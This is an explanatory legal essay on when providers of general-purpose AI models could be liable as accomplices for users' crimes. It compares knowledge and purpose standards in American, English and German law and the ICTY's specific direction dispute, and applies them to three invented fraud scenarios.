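# Knowledge or purpose: when general-purpose AI providers are liable for their users' crimes

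## What it means to be liable for another person's crime

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. The person who commits the wrong is the principal, and the helper is an accessory or accomplice. The most common form is aiding and abetting, in which the helper assists the principal and has a guilty state of mind. The driver of a getaway car is the standard example, but prosecutors and plaintiffs have tried to apply the same rules to weighbridge operators, solicitors, a parcel company and several social networks.

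The rules now matter to providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and make them available. Such a model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so a model that drafts a school newsletter can also draft a fraudulent letter that appears to come from a bank. Providers often know that some users commit crimes with their models, though they usually don't want them to. Whether that makes them accomplices depends largely on which state of mind the law requires of a helper. A knowledge standard requires only that the helper knew the help would assist the wrong, while a purpose standard also requires that the helper wanted the wrong to happen or acted in order to make it easier.

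The choice matters a lot because an accomplice is guilty of the principal's own crime, not of a lesser offence of helping. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), a leading English judgment on accomplices, explains that by assisting the act, the accessory shares in both the act and the blame for it. Someone must have committed or attempted the crime, but that person need not be caught. According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #22* (2018), which surveys American accomplice law, a court may convict the helper even if the principal has never been tried or has been acquitted. A provider therefore gets little protection from the fact that its user is anonymous and overseas.

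### The act of help

Even very little help can make someone an accomplice. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which arose from a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire, the US Supreme Court cited an old treatise for the rule that the quantity of assistance is "immaterial", and held that a person who helps with one part of a crime can be an accomplice to all of it. Standing by counts as help only if the bystander had a legal duty to act, as a police officer or a parent does.

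The help need not cause the crime either. In *State v. Tally* (1894), a man kept a warning from reaching a murder victim. Alabama's Supreme Court thought it enough that this made the killing easier, even if the victim would in all probability have died anyway. Under *Jogee*, the prosecution likewise does not have to prove that the help affected the outcome. *Causation and Repentance* (2008), a law review note that argues for a tighter rule, calls causation "almost irrelevant" for accomplices, though nobody can be guilty of murder as a principal without having caused a death.

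Help no longer counts if it has "faded to the point of mere background" by the time of the crime, as the judges put it in *Jogee*. In their example, from 1672, three men rode out to commit highway robbery, but one turned off down another road and was not an accomplice when the other two robbed someone later that day. Legal rules differ on help that never reaches the principal, such as a window left open for an intruder who doesn't notice and walks in through the door. Such help is no basis for complicity under the common law, the judge-made law that England and the United States share, but the attempt to help is enough under the Model Penal Code, a template statute that many American states have drawn on.

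A model that polishes one scam email, which the scammer then sends, easily gives enough help to meet this requirement. In a criminal court, its provider is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the scammer could have written the email alone or used a rival's model. That argument is stronger in American civil courts, which generally require "substantial" assistance. Some judges in the war crimes tribunals have also required "specific direction", meaning that the help was aimed at the crime itself and not at the recipient's activities in general. Elsewhere, liability depends almost entirely on the helper's state of mind.

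### Five states of mind

The Model Penal Code has the clearest definitions of criminal mental states. Section 2.02, reproduced in full in the UMKC law school's selection, *Model Penal Code*, defines four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Dutch and German law add conditional intent, which does not correspond neatly to any of the four. One example can illustrate all five. A woman lends her neighbour a ladder, and that night he uses it to burgle number 14.

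She acts with purpose if the burglary is her "conscious object", for example if she has a grudge against the people at number 14 and lends him the ladder so that he can get in.

She acts with knowledge if he has told her about number 14 and she lends him the ladder anyway, out of habit. Under the Code, she knows a fact, such as his plan, if she is aware of it, or if she is aware that it is highly probable and doesn't actually believe the opposite. Courts reach a similar conclusion through wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of confirmation. She knows a result, such as the burglary itself, only if she is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what she does. She doesn't need to know every detail of the crime. In a case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the conviction of a man who guided a carload of terrorists to a country inn,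 knowing that they meant to attack it but not whether they would use guns or a bomb.

Recklessness requires less than knowledge. Suppose a man with a criminal record asks to borrow a ladder at eleven at night and won't say what it is for. The lender sees that he may well be planning a burglary and hands it over anyway. In the Model Penal Code's terms, she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and her conduct departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The risk must be unjustifiable, so lending him the ladder because his roof is on fire would not be reckless.

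Conditional intent starts from those same facts and adds a question about her attitude. If she thinks "he may be off to rob someone, and so be it", she has seen a real chance of the crime and accepted it, and German and Dutch courts count that as intent. If she sincerely trusts that nothing will come of it, German law treats her as negligent. An American lawyer could call her reckless in both versions. (The Code's "conditional purpose" is something else: the burglar who means to hit the owner, but only if the owner wakes up.)

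The difference could matter a lot for AI. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026), an analysis that included public prosecutors, examines providers' liability under German law when users generate child sexual abuse images. It concludes that forbidding such images in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and may even be evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. The clause certainly shows foresight, but it is weaker evidence of acceptance, since a provider who rejected the risk would write the same clause. The paper argues more convincingly that missing or outdated content moderation suggests acceptance, while state-of-the-art moderation makes a charge of aiding unlikely.

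Finally, she is negligent if she does not suspect that he is planning a crime but should. He asked her when the people at number 14 would be on holiday, and a reasonable neighbour would have wondered why. Negligence alone does not make her an accomplice under English, American or German criminal law.

The Code ranks its four mental states, and proof of a higher one satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Anyone who is liable under a purpose standard is therefore also liable under a knowledge standard. The argument is about people who have knowledge but not purpose, like the woman who knows and always lends the ladder. She would not be liable as an accomplice under the Code, which requires that an accomplice act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense", as quoted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*.

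### Profit is a motive

A seller who was only in it for the money can still have had the purpose of helping a crime. Motive is why someone wants a thing done, and purpose is what they are trying to get done. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in part in *Rosemond*, observed that a person may go to work only to keep the family from destitution and still intend to do a full day's work.

So a profit motive neither rules out purpose nor establishes it. A useful check is whether the helper's gain depends on the crime. If the ladder's owner gets a share of the loot, she needs the burglary to succeed and is working for its success. If she charges five pounds for the evening, she gets her money whether or not the burglar goes through with it.

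English judges have been willing to convict the five-pound lender as well. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator told a driver that his lorry was overloaded but still gave him the ticket to take it onto the road. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding and abetting. Mr Justice Devlin reasoned that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder may be "interested only in the cash profit" and still be an aider and abettor. English lawyers call this state of mind an intention to assist, but in the Code's vocabulary it looks much more like knowledge. Using "intent" for both causes a good deal of confusion, and the *Rosemond* majority used it both ways in one opinion. It held that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about, but that a person who actively joins in with full knowledge meets that test, happily or not. In a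 footnote, the majority declined to decide the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", though he resembles an AI provider more closely than anyone else in the opinion.

### Which court, and whose wrong

A person can be criminally liable but not civilly liable on the same facts, or the reverse. A prosecutor seeks punishment and must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a victim who sues seeks compensation and has a lighter burden of proof. Devlin noted that his gun seller, though an accessory to murder, would not for that reason alone be liable in English tort law, the law of civil wrongs. American law does allow civil claims for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit over a terrorist attack, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, according to *Artificial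 Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers. Who can be prosecuted also varies by country. American prosecutors can charge a company, but German criminal law applies only to human beings, so the defendant there would be the company's legal representative or an independent developer.

A provider may also be liable for its own wrongdoing. If a fraud victim complains that the provider released a model with weak safeguards, the complaint is about careless design, and the provider need not have known of any fraudster. Negligence can be enough in a civil court. Criminal cases of this kind are rare and hard to win. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people, and the jury acquitted the company. "They should have known" is an argument about careless design, and in an aiding and abetting case it is at most a reason to suspect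 that the provider did know.

Some of the same evidence can appear in both kinds of case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points to records of internal testing, which might show that developers already knew their model could commit certain crimes. Jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, would tend to help the developer, because a plaintiff in a product liability suit must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after sale.

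### What a provider can see and stop

A provider's knowledge of what its users do, and its ability to respond, depend on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's own computers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The provider can therefore log requests, refuse them, close accounts and update the safeguards at any time. When another business builds the model into its own product, as a bank might for its customer service, that business can monitor the conversations too. With open weights, the provider publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, for anyone to download. People then run the model on their own machines and can retrain it, including to remove its refusals. The provider cannot see this use or recall the copies, so it can act only before release, by filtering the training data, training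 the model to refuse, testing it, or not publishing it at all. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that under German law the safeguards on a downloadable model must be state of the art at the time of download, while those on a hosted model must be state of the art at every request. They advise developers to prefer hosting. However, a host learns things about its users that a publisher of open weights does not, and under a knowledge standard that can count against it.

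### Three test cases

Three invented cases show where the standards divide. In all of them the model is general-purpose and the crime is fraud.

In case A, the provider has a hundred million users. Its abuse team estimates that a few thousand of them use the model to write scam messages, but doesn't know which ones.

In case B, staff have identified one account whose user has asked for letters in the name of a real bank, a script for pressuring anyone who phones back, and help sorting a list of customers over seventy. An employee reports that the user is preparing a fraud, a manager reads the report, and the provider keeps serving the account.

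In case C, the provider advertises on forums where fraudsters trade stolen card numbers, and sells its model there as the one that never refuses.

Case C meets even a purpose standard. It resembles Backpage, the classified-ads site whose staff, according to the indictment, rewrote prostitution ads to get them past the site's own moderation and coached advertisers on the wording. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. In case B, the provider knows about the fraud, but nothing suggests that it wants the fraud to succeed, so the outcome depends on whether the law requires knowledge or purpose. The closest real prosecution ended without resolving that question. In 2014, American prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for online pharmacies it allegedly knew were illegal. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they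 could prove knowledge and intent.

Case A is harder to classify than it looks. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, predicted that it would be difficult to prove that a model's creator knew of a particular group's misuse. The provider in case A has no such knowledge, but it is practically certain that some user will commit a fraud with its help, and practical certainty is the Code's test for knowing a result. A hardware chain that sells a hundred thousand ladders a year can be just as certain that some of them will be used in burglaries.

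## Ordinary sellers who knew: the two tests in national criminal law

Unlike the woman with the ladder, who was helping one neighbour, a shop sells the same goods to everyone, including strangers. Judges have been more reluctant to call the shopkeeper an accomplice, even one who knows exactly what a customer plans to do. American courts worked out most of the arguments between 1938 and 1967, in cases about counterfeit notes, sugar, stolen silverware, morphine and a telephone answering service. Prosecutors charged some of these sellers with aiding and abetting and others with conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime. The difference in charges affects how much each case proves.

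### Sugar, yeast and silverware

The modern wording of the purpose standard comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Peoni* (1938), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states. Peoni sold counterfeit notes in the Bronx to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey, who tried to pass them in Brooklyn. All three knew the notes were fake. Brooklyn and the Bronx are in different federal districts, so the Brooklyn prosecutors had to show that Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes. They argued that Peoni knew Regno would probably resell the notes, so the second sale was a natural consequence of the first.

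Hand answered that this was enough for civil liability, so an innocent person who took the notes from Dorsey could recover the loss from Peoni. But it was not enough for criminal liability. He reviewed English and American descriptions of accessories from the fourteenth century on and concluded that none of them depended on how probable the crime was. An accomplice had to want the venture to work and "seek by his action to make it succeed". Peoni had his money and didn't care what Regno did next, so the court reversed his conviction.

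Two years later, in *United States v. Falcone* (1940), Hand's court, the Second Circuit, applied the same idea to dealers in ordinary groceries. About twenty-two illegal stills had been running within fifty miles of Utica, New York, and prosecutors charged both the distillers and their suppliers with conspiracy. Joseph Falcone had sold 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in six and a half months to wholesale grocers who supplied the stills. Another dealer, Alberico, bought more than half a million pounds in three months while the stills were working, and very little after officials raided them. Hand assumed that all the suppliers knew where their goods were going, but still overturned their convictions. He held that a seller of innocent goods isn't guilty of conspiracy merely for carrying on a lawful trade while knowing that others will use the goods illegally. The seller must also promote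 the criminals' venture, "make it his own" and have a stake in its outcome.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed on much narrower grounds. The justices accepted that a jury could have found that Alberico knew one customer was distilling illegally, since he had refused him credit because "your business is too risky". But the charge was a conspiracy among the distillers, and no evidence showed that the suppliers knew the distillers were working together. The government had conceded that merely selling to a lone distiller, even while knowing what he was doing, was not a conspiracy with him, and it had not charged the suppliers with aiding and abetting the distilling itself. Lawyers often cite *Falcone* for the rule that knowledge is not enough, which Hand did hold but the Supreme Court did not have to decide.

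Judge John J. Parker took the opposite view in the Fourth Circuit's *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun kept stolen silverware in a closet and a cellar in New York. He sold a load of it to a travelling dealer named Zucker for $1,400, far less than it was worth, and Zucker took it to a pawnshop in Charlotte, North Carolina. The crime was carrying stolen goods across state lines, and Backun argued that he had no part in the carrying.

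Parker reasoned that someone who knowingly gives a felon the means to commit a felony is plainly guilty, even if he charges for them. A man who sells a gun knowing it will be used for murder "would hardly escape conviction" by showing that he got the full price. The seller "assents" to the crime because he could refuse to sell. Parker limited the argument to felonies, the more serious class of crimes. Because every citizen has a moral duty to prevent a felony and a legal right to use force against it, he could not see how a citizen could be free to equip the felon.

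Neither judge needed his rule to decide his case. Peoni knew nothing of Dorsey, so he might well have been acquitted even under a knowledge standard that requires practical certainty. Backun, on Parker's own account, was more than a mere seller. He sold to Zucker because second-hand silver had no market in New York and a good one in the South, where Zucker would take it, so he had purpose as well as knowledge.

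### Morphine by post

The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to the problem in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Direct Sales was a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York. One of its customers, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and sold morphine to addicts and dealers. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets in a little over two years, and by the end of 1939 his supply was enough for him to hand out 400 doses a day.

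Direct Sales had encouraged Tate to buy. It offered discounts of 50 per cent on narcotics and listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors stopped at 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27 per cent of the 204 convicted doctors had bought from it, although the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers. Direct Sales stopped offering the 5,000-tablet lots but kept the discounts. When Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, it sent him 1,000, told him to order the other 100 separately, and attached a red sticker suggesting that he stock up.

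Direct Sales argued that *Falcone* protected it because it had only sold goods knowing how the buyer would use them. The justices unanimously disagreed, largely because of the nature of the goods. Anyone may buy sugar, so a big order is at most suspicious, whereas a big order for morphine can be conclusive proof that the seller knows of the illegal use. The nature of the goods also bears on intent. Discounts on sugar bring in more lawful customers, but discounts on morphine mostly bring in more addicts, so a company that pushes morphine is promoting the illegal trade. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that "the step from knowledge to intent and agreement may be taken" where there is "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". The company's stake was the profit it could make only by encouraging Tate.

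The Court limited its ruling in a footnote, where it allowed that sellers might have "a fairly broad latitude of immunity" even for a continuous course of sales made with knowledge of the buyer's wrongful use, as long as they did nothing to stimulate the buying. That still helps a provider that knows about a criminal user and merely fails to act. The Court was less receptive to Direct Sales's claim that it had discharged its whole duty because Tate sent in the official order form for every purchase. A provider whose defence is that every user ticked a box promising to obey the law would be making much the same argument, based on a less official document.

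### The answering service

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) is the fullest judicial treatment of a seller who knows about his customers' crimes and is largely indifferent to them. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles, and several of his customers were prostitutes. A policewoman signed up, hinting broadly that she was a prostitute, and the office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get". After his arrest, Lauria complained that a rival service had 60 or 70 prostitutes as customers while he had only nine or ten. He kept separate records on them, which the police could see whenever they had a specific name. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He admitted knowing that one of them, Terry, was a prostitute, because he had been her client.

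Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, a misdemeanour, which is the less serious class of crime. The trial court threw out the indictment and the appeal court agreed. Justice Fleming had no doubt that Lauria knew, but he required intent as well, and he looked at when a court may infer one from the other. A seller who gives advice on the illegal use supplies direct evidence. Otherwise Fleming found three patterns in the older cases:

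- **A stake in the crime.** An English landlord let a room to a prostitute, from nine in the evening to two in the morning, at a grossly inflated rent. His income depended on her trade. Lauria charged his ordinary rates.
- **No lawful use.** Fleming's examples included marked cards, crooked dice and a racing wire that was of use only to illegal bookmakers. Nurses, models and faith healers also get phone calls at odd hours.
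- **A disproportionate volume of business.** The buyer takes far more than any lawful need would explain, as Tate did, or criminals make up a large part of the seller's trade. The prosecution offered no evidence of this against Lauria.

Fleming then added a category that fits none of these. He thought that the operator of an answering service "might be chargeable on knowledge alone" if he kept serving customers he knew were using it to extort a ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money. The same might apply to someone who sells petrol knowing that it is for Molotov cocktails. He held that knowledge alone is never enough for misdemeanours, but left the question open for felonies in general.

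Calling this an inference is odd, because the gravity of a crime is not evidence of whether the seller wanted it to happen. Presumably fewer sellers want a kidnapping than want a card game. Fleming's actual reason was that people have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from felonies than from petty offences. In effect, he proposed a knowledge standard for grave crimes but still described it as a test of purpose.

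### The test cases under both tests

In case B, the provider knows that one user is preparing to defraud elderly bank customers, but it keeps serving the account and so helps the user with each further letter the model drafts. On Parker's reasoning, this makes the provider an accomplice, because frauds of this kind are usually felonies, a manager has read the report, and the provider could close the account the same day.

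On Hand's reasoning, the prosecution needs something beyond knowledge, and *Lauria* is a guide to what that might be. The user pays the same subscription as everyone else, so the provider has no special stake in the crime. One account in a hundred million is not a disproportionate volume. Lawful use is a closer question. The model has countless lawful uses, but it is hard to think of one for a letter written in the name of a bank that never asked for it and aimed at customers over seventy. A court would have to decide whether the provider supplies a model or supplies these letters. The prosecution's position is rather stronger than it was against Lauria, because he only passed on messages that other people had composed, whereas the model composes the letter.

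The prosecution could also rely on the seriousness of the crime. Fleming's list includes passing counterfeit money, so it isn't limited to violent crimes, and taking a pensioner's savings is not obviously less serious. A California judge who followed Fleming's suggestion could let case B go to a jury on knowledge alone.

Case C, the provider that advertises to card thieves, also fits the *Lauria* patterns. It seeks out criminals, as Direct Sales did, and probably earns much of its income from them. Its advertisement is close to direct evidence of intent.

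The prosecution in case A fails under a purpose standard, because fewer than one in ten thousand of the provider's hundred million users are fraudsters, and the provider neither courts them nor needs their money. It is doubtful under a knowledge standard too. Parker was writing about a seller who knows what the buyer intends, and Fleming relied on Lauria's admission about a specific customer, Terry. The provider in case A knows only how many fraudsters use its service. As the treatise section *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* explains, the issue under the Code is whether the helper was an accomplice in a specific offence, and "not whether S was P's accomplice" in crimes in general. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove the provider's state of mind about a particular fraud.

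### Why the Model Penal Code chose purpose

The American Law Institute, the association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers that wrote the Model Penal Code, at first sided with Parker. Its 1953 draft would have made an accomplice of anyone who knew that another person was committing or meant to commit a crime and who knowingly and substantially facilitated it. The members debated the clause and rejected it. Section 2.06 of the final 1962 Code requires purpose.

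The Institute's published commentary lists people who risked conviction for the main crime under the draft, which troubled its critics. They include a landlord who lets a house knowing that the tenant will open a brothel in it, a telephone company that knows a line is serving a bookmaker, a clerk who puts through a shipment he knows to be illegal, and a farm boy who clears the ground for a still. The commentary describes a conflict between sellers' freedom to do lawful business without policing their customers and the community's interest in preventing help with crime. One section had to cover every offence from gambling to murder, and the Institute preferred a rule too narrow for some cases to one too broad for others.

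Section 2.06 relaxes the purpose requirement when a crime includes a result, such as a death. The accomplice must still have the purpose of helping with the conduct, but towards the result needs only the state of mind that the crime itself requires. Someone who urges a driver to race through a town can thus be an accomplice to manslaughter without wanting anybody to die. This doesn't help a prosecutor in case B, because the provider lacks the purpose of helping with the fraudster's conduct.

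The choice left a gap for people who help a serious crime knowingly but without purpose. New York's legislature filled it with a lesser offence, criminal facilitation, in a penal code that took effect in the year *Lauria* was decided. A person commits the basic offence if he believes it probable that he is aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, and his conduct gives that person the means or opportunity and in fact helps them commit a felony. Belief in a probability is less than knowledge in the Model Penal Code's sense, so the offence covers more people than a knowledge test would. The penalty is correspondingly light, a misdemeanour with a maximum of less than a year in jail. If the helper believes that the other person intends one of the gravest felonies, such as murder, and helps to bring it about, facilitation is a felony with a maximum of fifteen years.

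Case B fits the basic offence almost word for word, provided that the user goes on to commit a fraud and the letters help. Case A still fits badly, because the statute covers aid to "a person" who intends a crime, and the provider does not believe that any particular user intends one. Arizona and Kentucky also have facilitation offences, though theirs require knowledge. Critics of the 1953 draft objected most to treating a knowing supplier as a fraudster or a murderer, and facilitation statutes let a prosecutor charge the supplier without doing so.

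### What *Rosemond* requires

The provider in case B would more likely face a federal charge, such as wire fraud. The leading case on federal accomplices is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Rosemond and two others drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and someone from the car opened fire. Witnesses disagreed about who fired, so the government argued that even if Rosemond had not, he had aided the use of a gun in a drug deal.

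Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion requires an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate the whole of it. Intending to help with an ordinary drug sale is therefore not enough to convict someone of aiding an armed one. The trial judge had let the jury convict Rosemond even if he learned of the gun only when it was fired. The Court held that he needed "advance knowledge", gained while he could still act on it, "most notably, opt to walk away". It set aside the appeal court's judgment and sent the case back.

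Kagan quoted Hand's test from *Peoni* as canonical, but Parker might have agreed with her rule that active participation with full knowledge satisfies it. In her example, a getaway driver who wanted to rob a convenience store but gave in when his friends chose a national bank is an accomplice to bank robbery. So federal law requires purpose, but an active participant's advance knowledge of the crime proves it.

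In case B, timing is no obstacle, because the provider learns of the plan while it can still close the account. But it is uncertain whether the provider actively participates. A prosecutor would point out that the model drafts and sorts for the fraudster every day. The provider would answer that it runs an automated service for everybody, and is more like the gun-shop owner who sells without caring how the gun will be used, whose case the Court expressly left open. The provider's answer is probably the better one under *Rosemond* as it stands, since Kagan's examples are all people who joined a particular group in a particular crime. It is weaker if the provider's staff do something specific for the account, such as raising its usage limit or fixing a prompt that had stopped working.

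### England after *Gamble* and *Jogee*

English law treats sellers much more strictly. In *National Coal Board v Gamble*, the case of the overloaded lorry, much depended on who owned the coal when the weighbridge operator handed over the ticket, and Mr Justice Slade dissented. Someone who hands back property that its owner is entitled to demand doesn't count as aiding him, so the Board would have had a good argument if the coal had already belonged to the buyer. It still belonged to the Board, so the operator was free to refuse. A provider that has reserved the right to suspend an account is in the same position as the Board.

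A year later, the English courts considered how much a supplier has to know. Bainbridge had bought oxygen-cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that suspicion of some illegal use was not enough. He had to know the type of crime they intended, though not the date or the bank. The provider in case B knows more than that, including which bank the letters imitate.

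*R v Jogee* changed the law in 2016 for a different kind of accomplice. For some thirty years, English courts had convicted people who joined in one crime of a second crime committed by a companion, merely because they foresaw that the companion might commit it. Typically, a burglary or a fight had turned into a murder. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong, and that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer an intention to assist. The judgment changed less for suppliers. The judges approved *Gamble* and said that a helper, such as an arms supplier, need not positively intend that a particular offence be committed if it is uncertain at the time what the principal will do. After *Jogee*, it is harder to argue that the provider in case A is an accomplice merely because it foresees that some users will commit fraud, but the provider in case B remains at serious risk.

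England has an offence somewhat like New York's. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it a crime to do something capable of assisting an offence, believing that the offence will be committed and that the act will assist it. A defendant can be guilty even if nobody goes on to commit the expected offence, and the maximum penalty is generally the same as for that offence. The Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably, and the court must consider how serious the expected offence was and what the defendant says he was trying to do. If a prosecutor ever stretched the Act to cover a provider in case A, the provider would rely on that defence and probably succeed.

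### The German doctrine of neutral acts

German law starts with a broad rule and narrows it for ordinary sellers. Section 27 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. Conditional intent, which means seeing a real chance of the crime and accepting it, is normally enough. Read literally, the section would cover a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver despite an uneasy feeling about the customer. Scholars and judges have therefore developed a doctrine for "neutral" or everyday acts, which the helper would have done for anyone in the ordinary course of business.

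The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, set out the modern rule in a judgment of 2000 about bank staff who had moved customers' money abroad anonymously, hiding it from the tax office. The rule follows a scheme by the criminal law scholar Claus Roxin and depends on what the helper knows. If the principal's conduct is aimed exclusively at committing a crime and the helper knows it, the help loses its everyday character and counts as siding with the offender, so it is punishable however routine the service. If the helper merely thinks it possible that the principal will commit a crime, the help is normally not punishable, unless the risk is so high that the helper has in effect made it his business to support someone who is recognisably inclined to crime.

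The doctrine thus raises the ordinary German threshold for sellers from conditional intent to something near knowledge, but does not require purpose. It would make the responsible manager in case B an aider, because the manager knows that this user wants the letters only for fraud. The manager would face a lower maximum sentence than the fraudster, because section 27 requires the court to reduce the range of punishment for aiders. In case A, any given user is very unlikely to be a fraudster, and the provider cannot recognise the ones who are, so the exception for very high risks does not apply. It could apply to an account that a monitoring system has flagged repeatedly but nobody at the provider has reviewed.

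## The specific direction dispute in the war crimes tribunals

Under the German rule, a seller who knows that the customer is bent only on crime is guilty. The rule gives less guidance when the customer is an army that fights battles and also murders civilians. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, had to decide whether a general who supplied such an army, knowing about the murders, was an accomplice to them. In 2013 its appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved "specific direction", the requirement that he aim his help at the crimes themselves. Within a year, two other panels of judges rejected the requirement.

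### From Tadić to Mrkšić

The ICTY's statute makes a person who "aided and abetted" a crime responsible for it, but doesn't define the term. In December 1998, the trial judges in the case of Anto Furundžija supplied a definition after surveying older judgments. Under it, a helper must give practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and must know that this help assists the crime. The judges did not mention whether the help had to be directed at the crime.

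The phrase first appeared seven months later, in the appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, the first man to stand trial at the tribunal. The judges were mostly explaining joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that makes people who share a criminal plan liable as perpetrators. To distinguish it from aiding and abetting, they wrote that an aider's acts are "specifically directed to assist, encourage or lend moral support to" a particular crime, while a member of the enterprise need only do something that "in some way" furthers the plan.

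Later panels copied the sentence, usually without applying it. In 2007, in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the appeal judges said that a finding of specific direction would "often be implicit" in a finding that the help had a substantial effect. Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army officer who had failed to prevent the torture of prisoners in his charge, later relied on specific direction to argue on appeal that helping by doing nothing should require a guiltier state of mind. In *Mrkšić and Šljivančanin* (2009), the judges replied that specific direction concerned the act, not the state of mind, and was "not an essential ingredient" of the act. Another panel endorsed that remark in December 2012.

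### The general who supplied the Bosnian Serb army

Momčilo Perišić was the most senior officer of the Yugoslav Army from August 1993 to November 1998, when Yugoslavia consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Across the border, the Bosnian Serb army under Ratko Mladić was besieging Sarajevo, where its snipers and artillery killed hundreds of civilians. In July 1995 the army captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and killed thousands of Muslims.

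The ICTY's *Perisic Appeal Judgement* (2013) lists what the Yugoslav Army sent to Mladić, often without asking for payment: rifles, machine guns, cannons, grenades, rocket launchers, mines, mortar shells and anti-aircraft ammunition. The army also trained his troops and helped with their communications. Perišić persuaded the Supreme Defence Council, where the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro made the decisions, to create the 30th Personnel Centre. This unit let Yugoslav officers serve with the Bosnian Serbs and keep their Yugoslav pay, housing and medical care. The council had decided to help Mladić before Perišić took office, but Perišić argued for continuing the help and could approve or refuse individual requests.

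The trial judges found that without these supplies Mladić's army would have been "hampered" in its operations in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. Mladić later wrote to thank the Yugoslav authorities for their "invaluable" assistance. The judges also found that Perišić knew about the crimes from diplomatic cables, intelligence reports, Security Council resolutions and the press. On 29 July 1995, about two weeks after Srebrenica fell, he briefed the council again and it decided to continue the aid.

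In September 2011 the trial judges convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting murder, persecution and attacks on civilians, and sentenced him to 27 years, according to the ICTY's media summary, *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013). The sentence also covered a rocket attack on Zagreb by Serb forces in Croatia, for which they held him responsible as a commander. The appeal judges overturned that part on unrelated grounds, because the evidence did not prove that he controlled the men who fired.

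### Why the appeal judges acquitted him

On 28 February 2013, four of the five appeal judges voted to reverse Perišić's convictions for aiding and abetting and ordered his release. They first held that the *Tadić* definition was still the law. They reasoned that the remark in *Mrkšić* was a single sentence in a discussion of state of mind, and that the only judgment it cited treated specific direction as an element. In their view, the *Mrkšić* judges would not have overturned a settled definition in passing.

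The judges explained that almost nobody had analysed the requirement before because earlier helpers had been close to the crimes. If a man guards prisoners so that others can shoot them, the aim of his help is obvious. But if the helper is remote from the crime, his help might have been for something else, so a court must consider direction explicitly. Perišić was remote because the two armies were independent of each other and based in different territories, and because no evidence placed him at the planning or commission of the crimes. A helper could also be remote in time, as in an earlier case in which a man had unloaded weapons six months before an attack. The judges stressed that a court could still convict a remote helper, as long as it explained how the evidence proved direction.

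The next step in the judges' reasoning concerns any supplier of useful goods, because general assistance that the recipient could use for both lawful and unlawful activities will in most cases "not be sufficient, alone" to prove specific direction. The judges therefore asked whether the Bosnian Serb army was an organisation whose "sole and exclusive purpose was the commission of crimes", and decided that it was not, but was "an army fighting a war". The trial judges had called its strategy "inextricably linked to" crimes against civilians, but had not found that everything it did in Sarajevo or Srebrenica was criminal. The council's policy did not single out the crimes either. Its minutes dealt with costs, salaries, and what to do about officers who sent supplies without permission.

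The judges then considered Perišić's own conduct. Mortar shells and rifles are normal equipment for lawful fighting, and the prosecution had not proved that the ammunition found at the crime scenes came from Yugoslavia. The officers' pay and housing matched what they had received at home, so nothing suggested that anyone had "tailored" these benefits to help them commit crimes. Supplies went to many parts of Bosnia, and Perišić refused requests that came outside official channels. The judges accepted that the scale of the aid and his knowledge of the crimes were circumstantial evidence of specific direction, but they could convict him on such evidence only if it left no other reasonable explanation. They thought it reasonable to conclude that he was helping a war effort rather than the crimes.

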